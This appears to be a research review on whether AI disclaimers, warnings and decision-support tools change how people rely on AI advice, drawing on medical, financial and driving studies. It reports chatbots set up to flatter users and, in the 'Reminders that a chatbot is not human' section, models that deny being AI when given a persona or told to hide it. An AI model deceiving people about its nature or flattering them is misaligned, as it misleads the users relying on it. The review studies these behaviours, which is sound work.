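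## Whether warnings about AI change how people use its answers

Researchers have tested AI disclaimers directly, by giving people AI advice with and without a warning. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to flatter them. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. Participants saw one of four versions of the screen, chosen at random, which differed only in the banner above the conversation:

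- No label: there was no banner.
- Basic label: "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- Flattery label: the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- Flattery and harm label: the same text, plus a sentence about the damage this does to people's relationships and well-being.

After eight messages, participants rated the chatbot. They also said whether they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

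The basic label had no detectable effect on any of these answers. The two labels about flattery slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. Moral trust in it fell by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and trust in its performance fell by 0.11. A gap of 0.18 means that a random person who saw the label will be less trusting than a random person who didn't about 55% of the time. People who saw either flattery label also found the chatbot less objective and were less inclined to use it again.

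But neither label reliably changed how people judged their own behaviour. Their belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 with the flattery label and 0.09 with the longer one, and either drop could be due to chance. Their willingness to make amends rose by 0.06 with the flattery label and fell by 0.01 with the longer one.

The paper's title is somewhat stronger than this evidence supports. The drop of 0.09 in feeling right is not much smaller than the drop of 0.11 in performance trust, which was statistically significant. The researchers decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect that mattered, and their results can't rule out a drop of up to 0.20 in feeling right. The evidence on making amends is firmer for the longer label, where the plausible improvement was at most 0.09. Everyone talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment didn't measure how much influence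 the flattery had for the labels to undo.

People can trust a chatbot less and still be swayed by it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, and none of the labels reduced that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but doubt that it has flattered them.

Flattery is also unusually hard to check. A user who doubts a chatbot's assurance that they were right to leave a friend out of a party can't look up the answer, as they could with a drug dose. Warnings might therefore work better for factual mistakes than for flattery.

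### How to tell whether people rely on the right answers

A test of whether warnings help people judge AI advice has to count both kinds of mistake, following wrong advice and rejecting right advice. In an invented example, an AI gives 100 right pieces of advice and 100 wrong ones. Without a warning, people follow 70 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones. After a warning, they follow 60 and 50. Over-reliance falls by a sixth, but people make 110 correct choices in both cases. Before the warning they follow 70 right pieces of advice and reject 40 wrong ones, and after it they follow 60 and reject 50. They have become more suspicious but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

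A warning like this can still be worthwhile if following wrong advice does far more harm than following right advice does good. For a system that is right 95% of the time, the harm from following each wrong piece of advice would have to be more than 19 times the benefit from following each right one.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and answer again. The study uses three measures to distinguish the two kinds of mistake. They include only cases where the advice differed from the first answer, because otherwise participants have nothing to decide.

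- Relative reliance on the AI is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's answer, out of those where switching would have helped.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people kept their own answer, out of those where switching would not have helped.
- The appropriate reliance ratio is the rate at which people follow helpful advice divided by the rate at which they follow unhelpful advice. At 1, people follow both equally often, so they can't tell them apart. Higher is better.

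A warning can improve the ratio just by making people follow less advice. In the invented example, the ratio rises from 70/60, or 1.17, to 60/50, or 1.20, although the number of correct choices stays the same. If people followed only 20 right pieces of advice and 10 wrong ones, the ratio would be 2, but they would still make 110 correct choices. Telling whether a warning has improved the ratio in this way requires the other two measures.

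### A disclaimer that helped with one task

Bo and colleagues asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of two jars. GPT-4o supplied the advice, and the researchers arranged for half of the advice on the LSAT questions to be wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for correct answers.

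One group saw the advice unaltered. A second group also saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem." A third group saw the advice with red highlighting on the words the model had generated with less confidence. A fourth group saw an argument for the answer but had to work out the answer themselves.

These are the results for the law-test questions. The column of correct choices assumes 100 helpful and 100 unhelpful pieces of advice, as in the invented example.

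| Form of the advice | Followed helpful advice | Rejected unhelpful advice | Correct choices out of 200 | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 110 | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 127 | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 114 | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 121 | 1.54 |

The disclaimer did best and was the only change that raised the ratio by a statistically significant amount. It seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad, since they rejected more bad advice without following less good advice. The other two changes mostly made people more suspicious. A further benefit, found only in the disclaimer group, was that people who followed wrong advice gained less confidence in their answer than people who followed right advice.

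A plain disclaimer can work, but there are several reasons not to expect much from it. It made no clear difference to the jar estimates. If moving more than halfway towards the AI's figure counts as following it, people with the disclaimer followed 74% of helpful advice, compared with 80% without it, and rejected 47% of unhelpful advice, compared with 39%. For 100 pieces of each kind of advice, that makes 121 correct choices instead of 119, which is close to the invented example.

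The good result may also be luck. The researchers compared the ratio in twelve ways, because they tested three changes on the law questions and on three definitions of following advice for the jars. If none of the changes did anything and the twelve tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. (The tests overlap, so the true chance is somewhat lower.)

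The disclaimer also didn't clearly raise the number of questions people finally got right. One reason is that people can be right to reject the AI's advice and still give a wrong answer. If someone picks option A, the AI recommends option B and both are wrong, the person is right to reject B but still gets the question wrong by sticking with A. This must have been common, because participants got only 36% of the law questions right on their own.

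Finally, all participants had to think about each question before seeing any advice, which many chatbot users don't do. The participants also saw the disclaimer only a few times. Bo and colleagues doubt that its effect would last in long-term use.

In all four groups, people's confidence in their law-test answers rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. This is a problem for any design that relies on users to catch errors, because users who feel sure of an answer have little reason to recheck it.

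### The notice under ChatGPT's answers

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's familiar notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, the researchers presented an argument for the other and attributed it to ChatGPT. Half of the students also saw the notice, displayed prominently. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it.

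The title is again a little too confident. Students gave the AI's advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier studies, so a warning had little reliance left to reduce. The data are also compatible with the notice halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them.

The trial also can't show whether the notice made students rely on the AI more appropriately. The researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, so changing one's mind was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The notice may have made students think. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the students who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

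### Doubting, checking and relying

Nearly every study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed recorded whether people relied on the AI, but few directly measured whether they had doubted the answer or checked it first. So when a disclaimer fails, it is often unclear whether people didn't notice it, didn't believe it, didn't check the answer, or checked and missed the error.

People can doubt an answer without checking it. In the interviews for *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners used ChatGPT to make charts from data. One said that ChatGPT can get "pretty big things wrong, and misrepresent data." Yet participants rarely checked its output, and when they tried to fix visible problems, they often failed. One person tried to make a chart easier to read and ruined the whole chart. A disclaimer would have repeated what these people already believed without giving them the skill they lacked to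 act on it.

People can also check AI answers out of habit, without doubting them. Users surveyed for *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) often described their checking this way, and only 8.5% reported that they rarely checked. Because these answers are self-reported, the true share who rarely check may be higher. But the finding suggests that designers could also aim to make checking a routine part of the task.

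People may doubt an AI and still accept its answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, who told people in advance that AI is an unreliable source. The warning lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims that an AI had written. Blanchard and colleagues also review a study in which 77 people used a chatbot to do quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. The researchers had inserted plausible errors into the chatbot's answers. Some of the people who relied on it most hesitated over a false statement but still accepted it.

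General distrust can also make people less accurate when the AI is right. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when its answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This finding compares different people, though, so changing someone's trust might not have the same effect.

Even training, a much stronger intervention than a written warning, doesn't fully protect people. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Those given a version with planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those given an error-free version. The trial shows that people who know about AI errors and have the expertise to spot them can still be misled. It doesn't show whether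 the training helped, because all of the physicians had taken it.

### Warnings that show people where to look

Some messages do more than raise doubt. Blanchard and colleagues compare general warnings with three alternatives:

- Explanations: the AI gives reasons for its answer. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, this made people rely more on right answers and on wrong ones.
- Sources: the AI cites where its information came from. In the same experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when sources accompanied them.
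- Descriptions of failures: users learn where this system tends to go wrong. Cabrera and colleagues found that such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three different tasks.

Explanations and sources both seem to make an answer more transparent, but an explanation can make a wrong answer feel complete without making it easier to test. A source makes checking easier because it gives the user something to compare the answer with. Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. Such contradictions are useful clues, but they are unintended, and a developer that improves its model's writing may remove them while leaving the errors.

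Descriptions of specific failures help users decide which answers to check when their time is limited. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, 8 of them wrong, and she has time to check 10. A general disclaimer gives her no reason to pick one answer over another, so on average she will check 0.8 of the wrong ones. Now suppose she learns that the chatbot is bad at doses for children, and 10 of the answers are about those doses, including 6 of the wrong ones. If she checks those 10, the same amount of work protects her from over seven times as many errors.

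A related approach changes the answer itself. Chatbots often sound equally sure of everything. Steyvers and colleagues compared a language model's internal confidence in its answers with how likely people thought those answers were to be right. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence. Such wording is a kind of disclaimer that, unlike the permanent notice, varies from answer to answer.

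Whether a confidence signal helps depends on how users read it. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, red highlighting marked individual words based on the model's confidence. A model can have low confidence in a word because a synonym would also fit, even when its confidence in the fact is high. Participants weren't told how the highlighting worked. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain version, and they did not clearly get better at deciding when to follow it.

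The evidence for targeted messages is promising but limited. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared high-risk and low-risk subjects within one experiment, so nobody has shown that people check more when they know a subject is error-prone. Few studies examine chatbots that real organisations offer to their customers. The organisation that posts the disclaimer is usually also advertising the chatbot as reliable. An airline has little to lose by saying that answers may contain mistakes, but it may hesitate to announce that its chatbot often gets refunds wrong. Customers could reasonably ask why an airline that knows about the problem hasn't fixed it.

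### How often models add a disclaimer

Permanent notices come from the company that runs the app. Language models can also include disclaimers in their answers, and several audits have counted these disclaimers.

The sharp fall in disclaimers mentioned at the start, from 26.3% of medical answers in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, comes from *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou. They asked each model 500 common medical questions, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer included a statement such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice." Advice to see a doctor didn't count, so the fall doesn't mean that models stopped giving it.

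The figure for 2022 also comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A comparison of models from one company is more convincing, and it also shows a decline. OpenAI's rate fell to 16.5% with GPT-4 and to zero with GPT-4.5.

Newer counts suggest that disclaimers are now rare in most models but haven't disappeared. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, asked five models low-risk health questions, such as the age limits for a vaccine. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how heavily it used disclaimers, and every model averaged the lowest possible score, 1.00 when rounded to two decimals. This result is less concerning because disclaimers matter less for such questions than for an emergency.

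In a November 2026 audit of mental health answers, Flathers and colleagues found that models differ widely in how often they include disclaimers. Each of Anthropic's models included one in at most 5% of its answers to patients and caregivers, compared with at most 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models and about 40% for xAI's Grok 4.6. Newer models don't always include fewer disclaimers than older ones, but some companies' rates changed abruptly. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer in over 90% of such answers, while the later Qwen 3.8 Max did so in at most 4%.

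The counts also depend heavily on the questions. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers about mental health. Flathers and colleagues later tested a model of the same name and found them in 12% of its answers to patients and 24% of its answers to caregivers. Questions about medication safety drew the fewest disclaimers in the first audit, but questions about medication drew the most in the second. Both teams reached the models through developers' interfaces, so their counts leave out the notices that a consumer app displays around the chat.

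If general disclaimers do little, users may lose little protection when they disappear. Occasional disclaimers could even be more useful than constant ones if they appeared where the model was likely to be wrong. Models do seem somewhat selective when they interpret medical images. Sharma and colleagues found more disclaimers on images that showed signs of serious disease. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, included them for 52% of the most suspicious mammograms, compared with 34% of all mammograms. But a serious finding isn't necessarily a doubtful one, so patients can't judge from these disclaimers how likely a reading is to be wrong.

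Models sometimes handle non-experts cautiously by telling them less. Xu and colleagues wrote each question in technical language and in plainer, less organised language. Answers to the plainer versions left out more key facts and next steps, and gave readers less help in judging the matter for themselves. Flathers and colleagues found a large gap in how often models recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When the question didn't mention medication, models recommended the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. This may be partly because the clinicians' questions always named the diagnosis, while the patients' questions often only described symptoms.

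Vaguer answers may be safer for someone who would otherwise take the wrong drug. But they also leave the people who know least with less information to check or discuss with a doctor.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some labels only identify the chatbot as an AI, and some laws now require such labels. They can matter a lot to someone who believes they are talking to a person, as may happen on the phone.

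For *Disclosure by Design* (2026), Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Southampton tested whether systems admit to being AI when someone asks. They put 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", to six text models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. They varied the instructions that a company using the model might give it:

- As a plain "helpful assistant", most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time.
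- With a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most disclosed it less than half the time.
- With an instruction never to reveal that they were AI, all of them disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time.

The persona failure is more worrying for ordinary users, because a company could cause it without intending to deceive anyone, just by giving its customer service chatbot a name and a personality. Even with an added instruction to always disclose, disclosure stayed below 25% when other instructions forbade it. Several of these models are now old, and each test was a single question in a new conversation, so current products may behave differently.

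Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to answer this question honestly, regardless of a company's instructions. That would protect people better than a label in small print, which a fraudster can leave out. But such training only helps people who think to ask, and a parent who hears a child's cloned voice begging for ransom money probably won't.

Reminders are harder to justify for people who already know they are talking to a machine. In a February 2026 paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo cite studies in which people became strongly attached to a chatbot companion they knew wasn't human. Some people confide in a chatbot precisely because they believe a machine won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder meant to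 weaken the attachment could strengthen it.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could harm users. A lonely person who is repeatedly told that their one source of support isn't real may feel lonelier, and in extreme cases the reminders might contribute to suicidal thoughts. They suggest timing reminders to suit the conversation and pausing them when they might do harm.

This opinion paper draws on related research rather than a trial of reminders, so the harm is plausible but unproven. The closest experimental evidence comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, whose basic label had no detectable effect on how understood or cared for people felt. But those participants discussed one conflict in a short chat with a chatbot that was new to them. Someone who confides in the same companion every night might react very differently.

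## Whether AI advice leads to better decisions

Even correct advice helps only if the recipient uses it well. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with medical problems in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026). They gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and asked them to respond as if it were happening to them at home. Participants listed conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

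Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which works out to a rate of 48% or slightly less.

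The chatbots made no clear difference to what people decided to do. That decision matters more than identifying the condition, because someone can rightly go to hospital without knowing what is wrong. People chose the best action in about 43% of responses, compared with 56.3% for the models alone and 20% for random guessing. Someone who always followed the models' recommendations would therefore still have chosen wrongly in about 44% of cases.

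### Where the right answer got lost

The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants. Accuracy therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points before the model named a relevant condition, and by at least 34 more afterwards, when the condition was on the user's screen but not in their final answer.

The first loss came partly from what users typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the opening message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The participants worked from a written description, whereas someone who is actually ill has to work out which sensations are worth mentioning.

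The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

The second loss came when users chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Users' judgment therefore added little, since picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have worked almost as well.

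Doctors deal with missing information by interviewing the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Chatbots can also interview people. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Tan, Thompson and colleagues gave 802 US adults one of two chatbots built on the same model. One led them through a structured conversation before a doctor's appointment, and the other had only minimal instructions. Patients rated the structured conversations higher, as did clinicians who didn't know which chatbot was which. The researchers all work for Google, which built the chatbot, and they measured how well it prepared people for an appointment, not whether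 people sought the right care.

Bean and colleagues ran their experiment between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are old by late 2026. No published study seems to have repeated it with members of the public and current models. Better conversation might close the gap, but newer models' greater medical knowledge couldn't have done so alone, because the older models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full description.

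Tests without human users can't settle whether AI advice leads to better decisions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers, but all three models sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing their participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results on a scenario did not predict how well real people would do on it.

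### An assistant that checks clinicians' notes

The strongest evidence that AI advice improves decisions comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that reads the officer's notes during a visit. Whenever the officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the tool checks it and shows one of three signals:

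- Green means no concerns, and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger. A pop-up appears, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the officer can still leave the decision unchanged, so the tool only advises.

Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, and 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

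The tool prevented a treatment error in about one in 14 visits. The published figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. That is a substantial improvement for a pop-up, though most errors remained.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the doctors rated notes, not patients. An alert that prompts a clinician to write down more can improve the rating without changing the care. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

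### What it took to make clinicians listen

An earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct and easy to act on. Making the tool automatic meant clinicians no longer had to remember to ask for feedback, but at first that wasn't enough.

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. It could also measure this for clinicians without the tool, because the software ran silently in the background of their visits. In the first month, the share was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing very little. Treatment errors that month were only 4.3% lower in the AI group, which could be due to chance.

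Penda then began a campaign in which respected colleagues explained the tool and coached other clinicians. Managers praised clinicians who used it well, and told each one how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% in the group with AI and stayed at 40% in the group without it. The drop doesn't show how much the coaching helped, because Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts.

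Those adjustments took a lot of work. Early versions raised red alerts over missing details that clinicians in these clinics don't normally record, and recommended tests the clinics couldn't do. If an alert arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient, it was also awkward to take the plan back.

If an AI is often wrong, ranking staff by how often they satisfy its checks would push them towards its mistakes. At Penda, more serious alerts did correspond to more treatment errors. Raters found these errors in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green.

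Clinicians may also have learned from using the tool. The share of visits in which its first check of at least one section came up red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes, although some may only have learned what the tool checked for in the notes.

### Did patients get better?

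In a later trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients.

After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result leaned the other way, towards a benefit. The central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would be about a quarter of all failures, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Too few patients in either group did badly for a trial of this size to show whether the benefit is real or due to chance.

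*AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) is a news release from NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial. Experts rated the AI group's notes higher, and the odds that the notes recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times as high. But the tool didn't clearly change how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure.

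The tool may have done so little for patients partly because clinicians still ignored much of its advice. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the panel thought their response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Penda added no incentives to follow the alerts during this trial, which could explain the small effect, but Agweyu and colleagues didn't compare clinicians with and without incentives.

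Some benefits may also take longer than two weeks to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound, a sign of a possible birth defect. Njeri, the clinical officer who heard it, credits AI Consult with helping her and says, "That's something I would have missed on any other day." A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. If she had sent the child home, the mistake might not have shown up in a count of treatment failures over the next 14 days.

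### People stop saying "I don't know"

Users of an advisory system have to recognise for themselves when they don't know enough to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments on whether they do. The researchers asked 3,132 participants six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants had access to AI advice, which was almost always wrong because the researchers had chosen details that online text rarely mentions.

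In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, which also measured confidence, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 but lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%.

Financial incentives helped a little. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked for the AI's advice less often and got more answers right. In the experiment that reminded them of the payments before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, while people without AI declined 41% of the time under the same payments.

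Part of this result is unsurprising, because someone who has just received an answer has less reason to say they don't know. If the answer is usually right, saying "I don't know" less often is an improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used wrong advice so that following it couldn't count as sensible. Their experiments therefore don't measure how often AI misleads people in practice. When they tried the questions on GPT-5.5 and two other recent models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

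The experiments show that people seldom noticed when the advice was worthless. The man with the tight chest might sensibly have rung someone because he didn't know what was wrong. A confident answer about indigestion could remove that reason to ring, even if the chatbot never told him not to.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

A system could avoid some of this harm by withholding advice that is likely to be wrong. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (October 2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested how people react to an AI that does this. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance. For each, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

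One group received advice on every decision. The other group learned at the start that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers compared how often each group switched to the option the AI recommended.

The effect of sometimes withholding advice depended on how people rated their own financial skills. The 115 people who rated themselves highest accepted the AI's advice in 53.3% of responses if it had sometimes withheld advice, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. For the other 340, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

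Among the self-rated experts, the gaps seem to have kept acceptance of the advice from declining. Experts who received advice on every decision accepted less of it over the session, although all of it was correct. Those with gaps also reported less mental effort, 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. Wolczynski and colleagues think the lower effort explains why this group stayed receptive, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

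The AI withheld advice at random, and the advice it withheld would have been correct. The experiment therefore measures how people react to missing advice, and a system that withheld only bad advice might help beginners as well. The "experts" were people who believed they were good with money. When the researchers sorted people by how accurate they actually were, the difference between the groups disappeared.

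### Showing more of what lies behind the advice

Another approach is to show users more of what the advice is based on. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The AI was right about 75% of the cars. The plainest display showed only the AI's overall verdict. The richest added separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details, with a written explanation for each.

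With the richest display, people followed right advice more often (77% of the time instead of 68%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35% instead of 44%). If the AI gave right and wrong advice equally often, people would make almost the same number of correct choices with either display. The extra detail made people more likely to follow the AI's advice but didn't make its errors easier to spot.

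Persuasion still raised the share of correct decisions from 62% to 67%, because the AI was usually right. On these figures, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the richer display does more good than harm whenever the AI is right more than about 47% of the time. But participants would have scored 75% if they had accepted every verdict. When they overrode the AI, they were wrong about twice as often as right.

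People were more likely to follow the advice when they could see that the photographs and the technical details agreed. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that this agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. Outside the experiment, agreement between two sources is often a sign that they are right, so relying on it may serve people better there. Disagreement should have been a reason to look more closely, but showing it didn't change people's decisions.

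### Expert and lay users

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* is consistent with the view that AI advice helps professionals but fails the public, though all 68 participants in the trial were medical students. Those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one case, a disease that inflames the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero.

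Users with more training don't necessarily benefit more, though. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Experts may know enough to catch the model's errors, but they may also be too confident to accept its corrections.

The settings also differ in many ways besides the user's training. The last column below is a judgment of how easily people could check the advice in each task, since none of the researchers measured this.

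| Study | User | Who starts the exchange | How often advice appears | Can the user check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Members of the public | The user | In reply to each message | Hardly |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinical officers | The system | Alerts only when it detects a likely problem | Often, by examining the patient again |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Online participants | The user in four experiments, the system in one | On request, or on every question | No |
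| Wolczynski and colleagues | Online participants, some of them self-rated experts | The system | On every decision, or on six of eight | Partly, by working through the options |
| Mishra and colleagues | People with experience of buying or valuing used cars | The system | On every car | Partly, from the photographs and details |

Researchers have tested some of these differences directly. Tan and colleagues held the model constant and found that people were better prepared when the chatbot led the conversation. Wolczynski and colleagues varied how often advice appeared.

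The evidence on whether people should have to ask for advice is weaker. Marcoccia and colleagues found about the same drop in "I don't know" answers when advice appeared automatically as when people requested it, but they tested the two in separate experiments. Penda switched from a button to automatic checks, but made many other changes at the same time.

No study has compared expert and lay users on the same tool and the same problems. The Kenyan results could owe less to the clinicians' training than to how the tool got its information. It read notes that the clinicians had to write anyway, so they didn't have to decide what to tell it. It also responded to decisions they had already made, whereas the people in Bean and colleagues' study had to describe the problem, sort through the suggestions and decide what to do.

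A lay user can also take AI advice to a professional before acting on it, but this can cause other problems. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment that gave patients a chatbot to use alongside their doctor visits. The chatbot changed what patients asked for, and doctors prescribed less and ordered more tests. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this was better care. Patients with the chatbot were less satisfied, found it harder to communicate with the doctor and were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

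Penda took on much of the burden that advice usually leaves with the user. Its staff tuned the alerts, coached colleagues who ignored them and checked whether the tool was making mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain has none of that support, and nobody will notice if they misread the answer. An assistant for the public could copy parts of Penda's design, such as reading a person's medical records and sending an alert only when something looks wrong. It is unknown whether this would work without the coaching, and the first month at Penda gives some reason for doubt.

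## Warning compared with acting: cars, prescriptions, browsers and coding agents

At Penda, AI advice changed little until managers adjusted the alerts and coached the clinicians who ignored them. A system that acts by itself doesn't depend on the user's response. Cars provide the most evidence on how much difference this makes, because manufacturers have sold both systems that only warn and systems that act. Forward collision warning flashes or beeps when a car is about to hit the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking, which usually includes the same warning, applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time.

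### Collision warnings and automatic brakes

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, made the best-known comparison. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) gives updated figures, which show that warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27%, and warnings with automatic braking reduced them by 50%. For rear-end crashes that caused injuries, the reductions were 20% and 56%. Braking can prevent injuries even when it starts too late to avoid the crash, because the car hits at a lower speed.

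Both systems were optional extras on most of these cars. Cicchino compared cars whose buyers had paid for a system with cars of the same model whose buyers hadn't. She counted only crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead, and adjusted for where owners kept their cars and for driver characteristics.

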